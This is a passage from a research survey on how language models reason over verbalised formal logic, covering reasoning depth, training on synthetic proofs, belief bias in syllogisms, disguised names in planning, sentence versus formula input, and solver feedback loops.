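| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95 | 91 | 87 | 83 | 70 | 70 | 59 | 54 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95 | 86 | 87 | 78 | 72 | 60 | 48 | 47 | 47 |

Qwen3-14B fits the description of a sudden collapse, dropping about 25 points between the sixth and seventh bands. The other two seem to decline more gradually, though unevenly, and both still beat guessing in the last band. All 16 models decline, but the evidence that they all collapse suddenly is weaker than the comparison with freezing suggests.

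The complexity score predicts errors only slightly better than counting steps. Its correlation with accuracy is −0.40, compared with −0.37 for the step count alone. But it does capture something besides length, since accuracy on questions with 14 to 17 premises fell from 78% in the least complex group to 50% in the most complex.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about verbalised rules. In the sample prompts, each formula appears beside its sentence, so the models did not have to rely on the English. The models' replies were also short. In an analysis of reply length, even the longest were about 415 tokens, whereas recent reasoning models often write thousands before they answer. The collapse, where there is one, may therefore be weaker evidence about models that can work at length.

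### What each logical word adds

A two-step question with "or" can be harder than a five-step question without it. Wang and colleagues varied both depth, the number of reasoning steps, and *expressiveness*, the range of logical operators the rules may contain, to separate their effects. They began with rules that use only "if … then", and added "and", "not", "or" and "for all" in turn.

Instead of only testing finished models, they measured how much training each kind of question requires. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a question several times and training strengthens whatever led to a correct final answer. For every depth D, they counted the training steps T until the small model Qwen3-4B answered 90% of new questions correctly. The results closely followed

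T = a · D^γ

where a is a constant and the exponent γ depends on the logic. If γ is 1, doubling the depth doubles the training. If it is 2, doubling the depth quadruples it.

| Operators in the rules | γ | Training needed when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| "if … then" | 1.05 | 2.1 times as much |
| and also "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| and also "not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| and also "or" | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
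| and also "for all" | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

Each "or" opens a branch that the model has to follow or rule out. Suppose it is told that Alice is a pet, and that if Alice is a pet, then Alice is a cat or a dog. It can't conclude that Alice is a cat without ruling out the dog, but it can conclude that she is a mammal, because cats and dogs both are. With "for all", one rule may apply to several individuals in the same proof, and the model has to keep them apart.

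More expressive questions also tend to have longer prompts, but length doesn't explain the difference. A 96-step question with only "if … then" was about 3,000 tokens long, and the model reached the target after 80 training steps. Eight-step questions with every operator averaged 744 tokens and needed 98 training steps. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the extra words themselves mattered. When they rewrote simple rules to include "and" and "or" without adding any reasoning, as in "If Alice is abcde and True, then Alice is bcdef or False", the exponent hardly changed.

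The pattern held for a model twice as large and, in the three simplest settings, for a model from another company. All these models are small, though, and the experiment measures how hard a skill is to learn, which may not match how hard a question is for a much larger model. This hierarchy also does not cover the cash rule, which states that a supervisor exists and relates two people. Wang and colleagues' rules contain "for all" but not "there is", and they describe properties of individuals rather than relations between them.

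Six larger models, which were not trained on these questions, also got worse with depth. GPT-4o was close to guessing at depth 8 and DeepSeek V3.1 at depth 20. Four models built for longer reasoning, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-397B, got worse later, but their scores fell markedly beyond depth 12. Each score rests on only 30 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

### Newer models and longer messages

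Zheng and colleagues tested eight models on 2,880 questions in ordinary English, with depths from 5 to 20. They varied depth separately from *width*, the number of extra "and" and "or" conditions spread over the rules, and included as many as 20 irrelevant rules. Accuracy fell as depth, width or the number of irrelevant rules rose. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, GPT-5.4 offered the best balance between accuracy and cost, and both handled irrelevant rules better than the other models.

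Models did better on true statements than on false or unknown ones. The program can create an unknown statement by leaving an "or" unresolved. For example, if everyone who works on Saturdays covers the till or the stockroom, and Carla works on Saturdays, we can't tell whether she covers the till. A model has to consider both possibilities, while for a true statement it can stop once it has found a proof.

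Before use, the questions went through a round trip in which a prover checked only whether the answer was still the same. This test is looser than comparing the formulas, because a sentence can change meaning without changing the answer to the question. The rules also cover only properties, so they can express that Ana is an employee but not that Dana supervises Ana.

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tests the newest models. To avoid ambiguous sentences, it gives them Prolog code and asks whether a statement is provable. The 2,400 questions range from depth 0, where the answer is among the given facts, to depth 22. Half of the statements are provable, and the other half are not because one fact that the proof needs has been changed.

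GPT-5.5 did best, staying accurate up to depth 16 and falling to 67% at depth 20 (guessing scores 50%). Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate up to depth 12, but dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near guessing at depth 22. Most of the eight models did no better than chance beyond depth 10. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what the best current models can do.

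The models fail a test that a Prolog interpreter finishes in half a second partly because the questions are so long. Every rule and fact is needed for the full proof, and their number grows quickly with depth. The median question is 2,500 tokens long at depth 10 and 62,000 at depth 22, while most models could write at most 64,000 tokens in reply. In Zheng and colleagues' test, by contrast, a question has one relevant rule per step, and never more than 20. A 20-step chain is a much smaller task with 40 rules to read, including irrelevant ones, than with thousands of lines.

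Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked questions of different depths about the same programs to separate the effect of depth from that of length. The table gives the average accuracy of four open models.

| Depth | Program with only what the question needs | Same-length program for every depth (about 2,600 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

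Both depth and length reduce accuracy. The first row is the most relevant to a company handbook, because at depth 0 the model only has to find a fact, with no reasoning. It almost always found the fact in a program of about 130 tokens, but failed about one time in seven when the program was 20 times longer. Some failures may have been unfinished replies, since two of the four models often ran out of tokens elsewhere in the test.

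Most handbook questions need only a few steps, so long chains of reasoning are unlikely to be the main problem when a reasoner sends facts and rules to a model. Sending the whole handbook when one page would do seems riskier. The reasoner can often select the relevant rules mechanically by following the predicates back from the question. If the chain is long, the reasoner can also carry out the first steps itself and send the results as new facts.

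### Training on facts from a formal source

Lenat and Marcus hoped that a reasoner could improve models by writing sentences for them to train on. Such sentences could teach a model facts it lacks or teach it to reason better. These two effects need separate evidence, and few experiments have tested both.

Google's KELM corpus (2021) is an early example of the first idea. Researchers used a language model to turn the English part of Wikidata, a public database, into millions of sentences. When they added these to the texts that a question-answering model could search, it answered factual questions better. However, the facts came straight from Wikidata, so this work didn't test the kind of conclusions that Lenat and Marcus wanted Cyc to derive from its rules.

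### Training on reasoning

The simplest method for the second idea is to show a model questions with complete written proofs. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ProverQA-style questions, and its score on the hard ProverQA questions rose from 33.6% to 68.2%. The model also gained 8.8 points on both PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, and 5.0 on the human-written FOLIO.

Other training sets gave worse results. Training on ProofWriter helped with PrOntoQA, which uses similar templates, but lowered the model's score by 13.6 points on FOLIO and 31.0 on the easy ProverQA questions. The model seems to have become too specialised in one style of question. Training on ProverQA probably avoided this partly because its English is more varied, but its rules are more varied too, and Qi and colleagues didn't test the two influences separately.

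In 2024, Terufumi Morishita and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on proofs from a synthetic logic corpus, using a method meant to limit forgetting. They reported gains of up to 30 points on logic tests and up to 10 on tests of mathematics and programming.

Zhang and colleagues had less success. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on increasingly complex questions, using both sentences and formulas. Its average score over five logic benchmarks rose by 3.95 points when it reasoned in writing and by 1.26 when it answered directly. Accuracy still began to drop at the same level of complexity as before training.

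The most careful comparison is by Wang and colleagues, who trained the same model, Qwen3-4B, on the same logic questions in several ways. In one version the model learned to reproduce correct proofs. In another it received a reward for each correct final answer and had to work out the steps itself. In a third it received a reward only for using the right answer format. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each version after training on questions of up to eight steps.

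| Training | New logic questions of the same kind | Average of eight maths and science tests | ZebraLogic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| Reproducing proofs | 97.3 | 24.1 | 4.1 |
| Reward for format | 37.4 | 49.4 | 62.5 |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3 | 55.7 | 75.1 |

The model that reproduced proofs was the best at the questions it had trained on and by far the worst at everything else. Wang and colleagues attribute this to specialisation and forgetting. Its correct proofs were also short, averaging fewer than seven statements, compared with about 50 for the model rewarded for correct answers. A habit of answering briefly in one fixed form would seriously hurt performance in competition mathematics.

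Morishita's result suggests that reproducing proofs need not be so damaging. The proofs, the models and the precautions against forgetting all differed between the two experiments, so we can't say which difference mattered. Lenat and Marcus proposed mixing a reasoner's sentences into a model's original training data, which neither experiment quite did. Still, among the methods Wang and colleagues compared, a reasoner was most useful for setting questions and marking the answers, and its proofs did harm when the model had to copy them.

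### What carries over to other tasks

With rewards for correct answers and questions of up to 14 steps, the average on the eight tests rose further, to 60.1%. The score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, doubled from 21.7% to 43.8%. The score on a set of science and engineering questions rose from 68.5% to 77.0%, but on Minerva, another mathematics test, it rose only from 40.2% to 43.7%.

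The expressiveness of the rules also affected transfer. Training on rules with only "if … then" never raised the average above 52.0%, even with questions 96 steps deep. In one mathematics problem, the untrained model considered only the obvious case, while the trained model also considered further cases and found the rest of the answer. Questions with "or" and "not" require splitting a problem into cases in this way, which may be why training on them transfers better.

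The content of the sentences can't have contributed, because "Alice is abcde" contains no useful information about the world. The model learned a way of working that isn't unique to verbalised logic. When Wang and colleagues trained it on another kind of logic puzzle, deciding whether a set of "or" conditions can all be true at once, the average reached 54.2%, close to the 55.7% in the table. Much of the benefit may come from practising on any hard problem whose answer can be checked exactly.

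The improvement has limits even within logic. Models trained on questions of up to 12 or 14 steps could solve somewhat deeper ones, but their accuracy fell to chance at about three times the training depth. The other tests all cover mathematics, science or logic puzzles, so they don't show whether the training helps with everyday tasks such as summarising a contract or applying a staff handbook, where the model also has to interpret the wording.

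### Training a translator

Verbalised formulas can also train a model to translate natural language back into formulas, as Lenat and Marcus proposed for Cyc. *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization* (2023) describes an early dataset of this kind, for which GPT-4 verbalised statements from two large libraries of formal mathematics. No suitable collection of paired formal and natural-language statements existed, and writing 100,000 pairs by hand would have been too expensive.

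When a language model does the verbalising, some pairs are wrong, and a model trained on them learns the mistakes. *Lean-ing on Quality* (2025) reports better results from carefully selected Lean statements and more detailed prompts than from a larger, more varied set. Informath's pairs largely avoid this problem, and training on them clearly improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's translations into Agda, although Ranta gives no figures. This improvement is in translation, so it isn't evidence that the model reasons better.

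### Three causes of a wrong answer

When a model answers a verbalised question incorrectly, the wording may be unclear, or the model may have ignored a premise or drawn a conclusion that doesn't follow. These problems need different fixes, so a single accuracy score isn't much help to someone building a system.

A reasoner might send a model the sentence "Ana handles cash and opens the shop or locks up" and ask whether Ana handles cash. If the reasoner's formula groups the last two parts together, the answer is yes. But the sentence can also mean that Ana either does the first two things or locks up, which makes the answer uncertain. A model that replies "uncertain" has reasoned correctly from a reasonable reading. Ranta avoids this ambiguity by using "either … or" and "both … and" like brackets, as in "Ana handles cash and either opens the shop or locks up."

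Some of the tests rule out unclear English as the cause of errors. Wang and colleagues allow "and" only before "then" and "or" only after it, so their sentences never mix the two on one side of a rule. Al-Negheimish and colleagues don't use sentences at all. Models fail on long questions in both tests, so clearer English would not be enough to prevent errors. In ProverQA, a model wrote the sentences and no prover checked them, so we can't tell how many errors come from the wording.

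Ignored premises are easiest to spot when a model writes out its reasoning. One FOLIO question includes the premise that Beijing has hosted both the Summer and Winter Olympics. Before its extra training, the model in Qi and colleagues' experiment wrote that there was no information about Beijing hosting a Winter Olympics, and answered "uncertain".

The same mistake is the most common one on the longest Prolog questions. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of 100 provable statements on the grounds that some condition lacked support, although the program contained it. GPT-5.5 often began a proof correctly and then treated a fact in the program as missing. A model may also answer "unprovable" correctly by luck. GPT-5.5 did answer it correctly 84 times at this depth, but identified the fact that was really missing in only 34 of those cases. In 21 others, it named a different fact, which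 the program could prove. Al-Negheimish and colleagues used GPT-5.5 itself to classify these explanations and checked a tenth of them by hand.

This bias towards "unprovable" is a problem for a reasoner that relies on a model's reply. "It doesn't follow" sounds cautious, so a person may accept it without asking which premise is missing. Asking the model to name the missing fact would help, because a program can then check whether that fact is in the original list. The experiments with GPT-4o suggest that shorter messages with the premises in order should make the mistake less common.

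A model can draw a faulty inference even when it has found every premise it needs. In another FOLIO question, the premises are that Robert Lewandowski left Bayern Munich and that players who leave a team no longer play for it. The model correctly concluded that Lewandowski no longer played for Bayern. But when asked whether he played for Bayern, it answered "uncertain" because the text didn't mention another team.

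A correct answer can also contain faulty steps. Wang and colleagues used a prover to check about 89,000 statements from correct answers by their reward-trained model, and it confirmed 94.6% of them. Each answer had about 50 statements, so a typical correct answer included two or three that the prover did not confirm, though some of these may be temporary assumptions that the checking program failed to recognise. In about nine out of ten answers, the final conclusion followed from the model's earlier statements. A reasoner that accepts only the final answer will miss the unsupported steps, and one that stores the intermediate statements as new facts should check each of them first.

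## How wording and prior belief change a model's answer

A formal reasoner gives the same answer to any two messages with the same logical form, but a language model may not. It may reject a conclusion because it sounds false, or misapply rules that it would apply correctly if they used familiar names or another notation. People who design the messages therefore need to know how much the wording, names and notation each change the model's answer.

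### Valid but hard to believe

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as:

- All mammals walk.
- Whales are mammals.
- Therefore whales walk.

This argument is valid, because the conclusion would be true if both premises were. It sounds wrong only because the first premise is false. An invalid argument can also sound right because its conclusion is true, as in "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers." The same pattern would show that mice are insects, since all insects need oxygen and mice need it too.

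People tend to reject valid arguments like the one about whales and accept invalid ones like the one about roses. Psychologists call this a *content effect*, or belief bias, and the best-known experiments on it date from 1983. Company rules can also trigger it. Suppose a reasoner sends a model the cash rule and adds that the shop's owner is an employee who handles cash. It follows that somebody supervises the owner. The model may reject this conclusion because owners don't usually have supervisors.

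Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 by hand and made three variants of each: one with nonsense words ("All blargs are zimons"), one with the premises in the other order, and one with both changes. On average, accuracy was 10.8 points higher on syllogisms where logic and belief agree than on those where they conflict. The table shows results for five of the models in percent, except the gap, which is in points.

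| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Gap | Same answer with real and nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 | 1.4 | 98.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 | 31.6 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 | 46.9 | 92.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7 | 75.4 | −13.7 | 82.5 |

However, the gap also depends on how often a model answers "invalid" regardless of belief. Of the 82 syllogisms where logic and belief agree, 64 are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A model that always answered "invalid" would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points with no influence from belief.

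Some of the models came close to doing this. Llama 3.3 70B correctly classified only 47% of the valid syllogisms but about 91% of the invalid ones. Those rates would produce a gap of about 23 points even if belief had no effect, so belief may account for only 8 or 9 of the 31.6 points. Gemma 3 27B did the opposite and accepted most arguments, valid or not. That alone would produce a gap of about −25 points, so belief probably influenced Gemma too, in the usual direction. The grouping also counts nonsense conclusions, such as those about "zimons", as unbelievable, although people have no prior beliefs about them.

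The last column is more useful to a designer because it compares answers to arguments with the same logic. It can also mislead, as with Llama 3.2 3B, which was consistent mainly because it rejected nearly every argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both consistent and right 99.3% of the time, so content effects were already very small in the best models of 2025, at least on short syllogisms.

### Truth and validity inside the model

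A fairer measure compares valid arguments only with valid ones, and invalid only with invalid. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, did this with 1,280 syllogisms about things such as labradors, dogs and canines. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, it got these shares right:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
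|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

A believable conclusion raised the model's accuracy by 39.1 points on valid arguments and lowered it by 30.5 points on invalid ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues define the content effect as the average of these two differences, which here is 0.348. A value of 0 means that belief has no influence, and 1 means that it fully determines the answer. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the effect fell to 0.096. For the newer Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

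Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for a cause in the numbers that the models compute for each token. They averaged these numbers over cases where a model was about to answer "valid", then subtracted the average for cases where it was about to answer "invalid". The difference is a direction in the model's internal space. They found a second direction for "true" and "false" the same way, using single statements instead of arguments.

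The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in the two main models (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The validity direction's similarity to the directions for harmlessness and for whether one word names a broader category than another was always close to 0. Adding the truth direction to a model's internal activations while it judged an argument often reversed its verdict on validity, so the overlap can affect the answer.

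Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the bias directly. Adding a direction that separates the task of judging validity from that of judging truth cut Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, with no loss of accuracy. But this requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a reasoner that communicates in text doesn't have. Written reasoning doesn't require that access, but how it reduces the bias is less clear, since the directions for validity and truth overlapped just as much when the models reasoned in writing. They suspect that models learn to associate validity with truth from ordinary texts, where valid arguments usually have true premises.

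### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams run their systems on the same language tasks. Task 11 of the 2026 edition asked teams to judge syllogisms by their logic alone. According to Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, it covered 12 languages, with and without irrelevant premises. The organisers ranked entries by

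score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

with both quantities in percentage points. The formula punishes even a small content effect severely. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, reached 95.3% accuracy with a content effect of 3.2 on the English validity task. That gave them a score of 39.1 and 19th place out of 35.

They then worked out how large a content effect would appear by chance. The English test had only 191 syllogisms, about 48 in each combination of validity and plausibility, so one mistake changes a group's accuracy by about two points. An unbiased model that is right 98% of the time would still show an average content effect of about 2.3, which cuts its score to less than half the maximum. Based on their simulation, only four of the entries showed a larger content effect than an unbiased system plausibly would.

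We can't conclude that language models no longer have content effects. The test was too small to detect weak ones, and many teams built their systems to suppress them. Kartáč and colleagues used a prover, and Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty for bias. The training data also contained mistakes. Of the 21 apparent errors that Kartáč and colleagues found in their validation run, ten were errors in the answer key. The key marked one argument invalid even though its conclusion, "There are no birds that are not flightless", follows from its premises, "Anything which is an animal is a flightless thing" and "Every single bird is an animal".

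The wording of a premise caused errors even when prior belief did not. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, had five combinations of model and prompt vote on each of the 960 training syllogisms. If the vote split three to two, a language model extracted the argument's logical structure, the solver Z3 checked whether it was valid, and its result replaced the vote. This changed the majority's answer 30 times, correctly in 19 cases. In the other 11, Z3 rejected a valid argument because the model had extracted the wrong structure.

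One argument given to a model began "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass. The model took it to mean that no humans are made of glass. It therefore seems safer to write "Every employee who handles cash has a supervisor, not necessarily the same one" than to use the double negative "No employee who handles cash lacks a supervisor".

### Disguised names

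Belief can lead a model to the wrong answer, but familiar words can help it find the right one. In Blocksworld, a classic planning problem, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. "Mystery" Blocksworld has the same rules but disguises the words. In one well-known version, "pick up" becomes "attack" and "stack" becomes "overcome". A symbolic planner performs equally well on both versions, but some early language models solved none of the disguised tasks. Critics took this as evidence that the models were relying on familiar words instead of planning.

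In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, each time replacing a larger share of the action and predicate names with meaningless tokens.

| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model never refused a task, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions. With only 40 tasks, small differences between neighbouring rows mean little, and the 95% confidence intervals for 0% and 100% still overlap slightly. The model is also from 2024.

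Newer models depend much less on names. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They wrote every task in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning, then replaced all names, including object names, with random strings.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
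|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (symbolic planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The better of these models lost a smaller share. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched a planner that won its category in the last international planning competition.

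Familiarity may have helped Gemini with some of the disguised tasks. Its written reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, from their structure alone. But its total fell only from 141 to 134 on the other four, which it never recognised. The strongest models no longer seem to need meaningful names. Such names still save work, because Gemini wrote much longer reasoning for the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

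### Sentences or formulas

A reasoner could send the model the formula itself instead of verbalising it. Most direct comparisons of sentences and formulas involve very small models. *Investigating Language Model Capabilities to Represent and Process Formal Knowledge* (Abi Akl, 2025) uses questions from FOLIO, which have three possible answers. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues, 2026) uses the competition's syllogisms, which have two. Kartáč and colleagues tested sentences and formulas on a model with 4 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a dash where the sentence and formula were not tested together as input.

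| Model | Trained on the task | Sentences | Formulas | Both | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | Yes | 90.1 | 61.3 | 89.0 | Abi Akl and colleagues |
| Flan-T5-base | Yes | 54.2 | 48.8 | – | Abi Akl |
| Flan-T5-large | No | 49.8 | 33.0 | 36.0 | Abi Akl |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 48.3 | 43.3 | – | Abi Akl |
| Phi-3.5-mini | No | 43.8 | 35.5 | 40.9 | Abi Akl |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | No | 84.2 | 79.2 | – | Kartáč and colleagues |

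Models did better with sentences than with formulas in every row, and adding the formula to the sentence never helped. Small models are trained on far more English than logic, which probably explains most of the difference.

A notation closer to English narrows the gap. CLIF, a standard format for exchanging logic between programs, uses words for logical symbols, so ∀x(Employee(x) → Paid(x)) becomes "forall x (employee(x) implies paid(x))". After training, Flan-T5-large scored 61.6% on Abi Akl's questions in CLIF and 66.0% on the same ones written as sentences. The smallest model, Flan-T5-small, scored 43.8% on both.

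*Are you Talking Logic to Me?* (Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues, 2026) extended this comparison to more notations and a second set of questions, P-FOLIO. It reports F1, a measure of accuracy that accounts for unequal numbers of each answer. Random guessing would score about 0.33. On P-FOLIO, the trained Flan-T5-large scored 0.69 with sentences, 0.51 with CLIF and 0.28 with standard formulas.

Flan-T5-small scored 0.35 with a notation made mostly of plus and minus signs and 0.13 with sentences, on a test of only 61 questions. Guessing would score about 0.35. Three slightly larger models without training also scored below the guessing level in most notations, so these results do not show that any notation helps a small model reason.

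Prior belief also affects a model's answer when the problem is written in formulas. In the experiment by Kartáč and colleagues, the content effect was 14.7 points with sentences and 20.2 with formulas. The formulas still contained meaningful names, so a model could notice that a conclusion about birds was false. When a prover judged the formulas instead, accuracy rose to 95.8% and the content effect fell to 2.3 points, so the formulas were mostly correct.

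Abi Akl and colleagues found a content effect of 8.6 points when a model that had also trained on FOLIO received sentences and formulas together, compared with 9.6 points for sentences alone. This one-point difference is no evidence that the formulas helped, because Kartáč and colleagues calculate that an unbiased model of similar accuracy would show an effect of 4 to 5 points on this test by chance.

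Larger models may do better with formal input, at least in planning. The latest version of *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on planning satellite observations. With one worked example in the prompt, 57% of the plans were valid when the task was in PDDL and 10% when it was in English. When an English prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, 96% of the plans obeyed the rules but only 17% reached the goal.

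The models' understanding may explain only part of this gap. A program with fixed rules converted the English answers into formal actions, and it may have converted some of them incorrectly. About a third of the attempts across the whole experiment produced no usable plan, and the percentages leave these out. The English description of the goal may also have been unclear, which would explain plans that obeyed the rules but missed the goal.

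### Describing a graph in words

Wording can matter even when every sentence is clear. The facts about who supervises whom form a graph, with a point for each person and a link from each supervisor to each person they supervise. A program can list the links one at a time ("Dana supervises Ana. Dana supervises Carla.") or group them by supervisor ("Dana supervises Ana and Carla."). Both versions contain the same facts, but the second makes it easier to count the people Dana supervises.

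In *Talk like a Graph* (2023), Bahare Fatemi, Jonathan Halcrow and Bryan Perozzi described the same graphs to language models in several ways, for example as numbered points or as friendships between named people, and asked simple questions such as whether two points are connected. Choosing the right description improved the results by between 4.8% and 61.8%, depending on the question. Listing each point with all its neighbours often worked well. Yuyao Ge and colleagues later found that models also do better when the links are listed in a systematic order rather than a random one.

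In *Let Your Graph Do the Talking* (2024), Perozzi, Fatemi and colleagues then replaced the description with numbers, which a small trained network produces from the graph and feeds directly to the language model. This raised accuracy by up to 73 percentage points on the same kind of questions, but people can't read the numbers, and each language model needs its own trained network. All these experiments used models that are now old, so the size of the effects may have changed. Grouping related facts takes no extra work, though, because a verbaliser can do it automatically.

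### Choosing what to send

Sentences are the best choice for a small model, but either sentences or formulas may work for a large one. A designer using a large model should test both on the actual rules, because no experiment described here compares them on a strong model with rules like those in a staff handbook.

Sending both the sentence and its formula is most useful when the sentence is ambiguous, as the cash rule is, because the formula shows which reading is right. The experiments above don't test this benefit, because most of their sentences are already clear. The extra text also makes the model slower. Gemma 2 2B took 37 minutes to answer one set of questions with sentences and CLIF together, compared with 30 for sentences alone. A designer could therefore reserve formulas for rules that a grammar such as Informath's can parse in more than one way.

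Neutral names help when a strong model has to work out what follows from rules that conflict with common knowledge. In the shop owner example, the reasoner could replace "owner", "employee" and "handles cash" with invented words, keep a list of the replacements, and restore the real names in the reply. Unfamiliar names may hurt a weaker model more than they help it. Letting the model reason in writing before it answers is simpler and should be tried first, since it nearly eliminated the content effect in Qwen3-14B.

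The real names have to stay if the task depends on their meaning, for example if the model has to connect covering the till with handling cash, interpret a customer's remark or identify a rule that looks like a mistake.

For an important conclusion, the reasoner can send the model the question twice, once with real names and once with neutral ones. If the answers differ, the names have probably influenced one of them. Matching answers can still be wrong. Llama 3.2 3B gave the same answer to both versions in 92% of such pairs but was right only 59% of the time. When the reasoner already has all the relevant formulas, it should check the conclusion itself.

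## What models do with a solver's feedback

A model can use feedback from a formal reasoner to correct its answer. The model proposes an answer, a solver or plan checker tests it, and a program describes the result in words. If the answer fails, the model revises it and the checker tests it again, until an answer passes or the model runs out of attempts.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, gave this loop a general design called LLM-Modulo. Several critics check each proposal. Hard critics test correctness, for example whether each action in a plan is possible when its turn comes. Soft critics judge qualities such as style, and may be language models. A controller combines their comments into the next prompt. The title's claim that LLMs can't plan is out of date, since the best models now rival leading planners,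 but the design doesn't depend on that claim.

The loop never returns an answer that a hard critic rejects, but it succeeds only if the model eventually proposes a correct one. Researchers disagree about how much detailed feedback helps the model do that.

### One failure, four messages

Suppose a model is planning a shop's shifts for next week and proposes that Ana handle cash every day. Everyone who handles cash must have a supervisor on the same shift, but Dana is the only supervisor and is off on Saturday. A reasoner could report this failure in four ways.

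| Message | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare rejection | "This proposal is not valid." |
| Violated rule | "This proposal breaks the rule that everyone who handles cash has a supervisor on the same shift." |
| Counterexample | "On Saturday, Ana handles cash and Dana is off, so nobody on the shift supervises Ana." |
| Minimal unsatisfiable core | "These statements cannot all be true: Ana handles cash every day. Everyone who handles cash has a supervisor on the same shift. Only Dana supervises. Dana is off on Saturday." |

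The counterexample shows which day causes the problem. The core gives the whole reason, so a careful reader can see that replacing Ana with Ben won't help.

A solver finds the counterexample during its ordinary search, but finding a core takes a little more work. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) starts with all the constraints and removes them one at a time. If the rest still contradict one another, the constraint stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in. In our example, this would remove a rule about name badges and leave the four statements in the table.

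### Early tests on planning

The first experiments suggested that the level of detail in the feedback hardly matters. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) gave GPT-4 Blocksworld tasks and up to 15 rounds of feedback from a plan checker. With one attempt and no feedback, 40% of its plans were valid. Telling it only whether a plan was valid raised this to 74%, and identifying either the first error or all the errors raised it to 86%.

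Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the amount of detail in the feedback made little difference. However, each feedback score comes from only 50 tasks, so the gap between 74% and 86% is only six tasks, too few to tell a useful effect from chance. The larger increase, from 40% to 74%, is between one attempt and up to 15.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) separated the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts. In one version of the test, GPT-4 received the same prompt 15 or 25 times, with no feedback and no record of earlier answers. A task counted as solved if the checker accepted any of the answers. The table shows the percentage solved out of 100 tasks of each kind. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, linked points must have different colours.

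| Task | One attempt | Bare verdict | First error | All errors | 15 fresh guesses | 25 fresh guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Blocksworld with disguised words | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Fresh guesses work because a reliable checker needs only one of them to be right. If each guess is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k guesses is right is

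1 − (1 − p)^k

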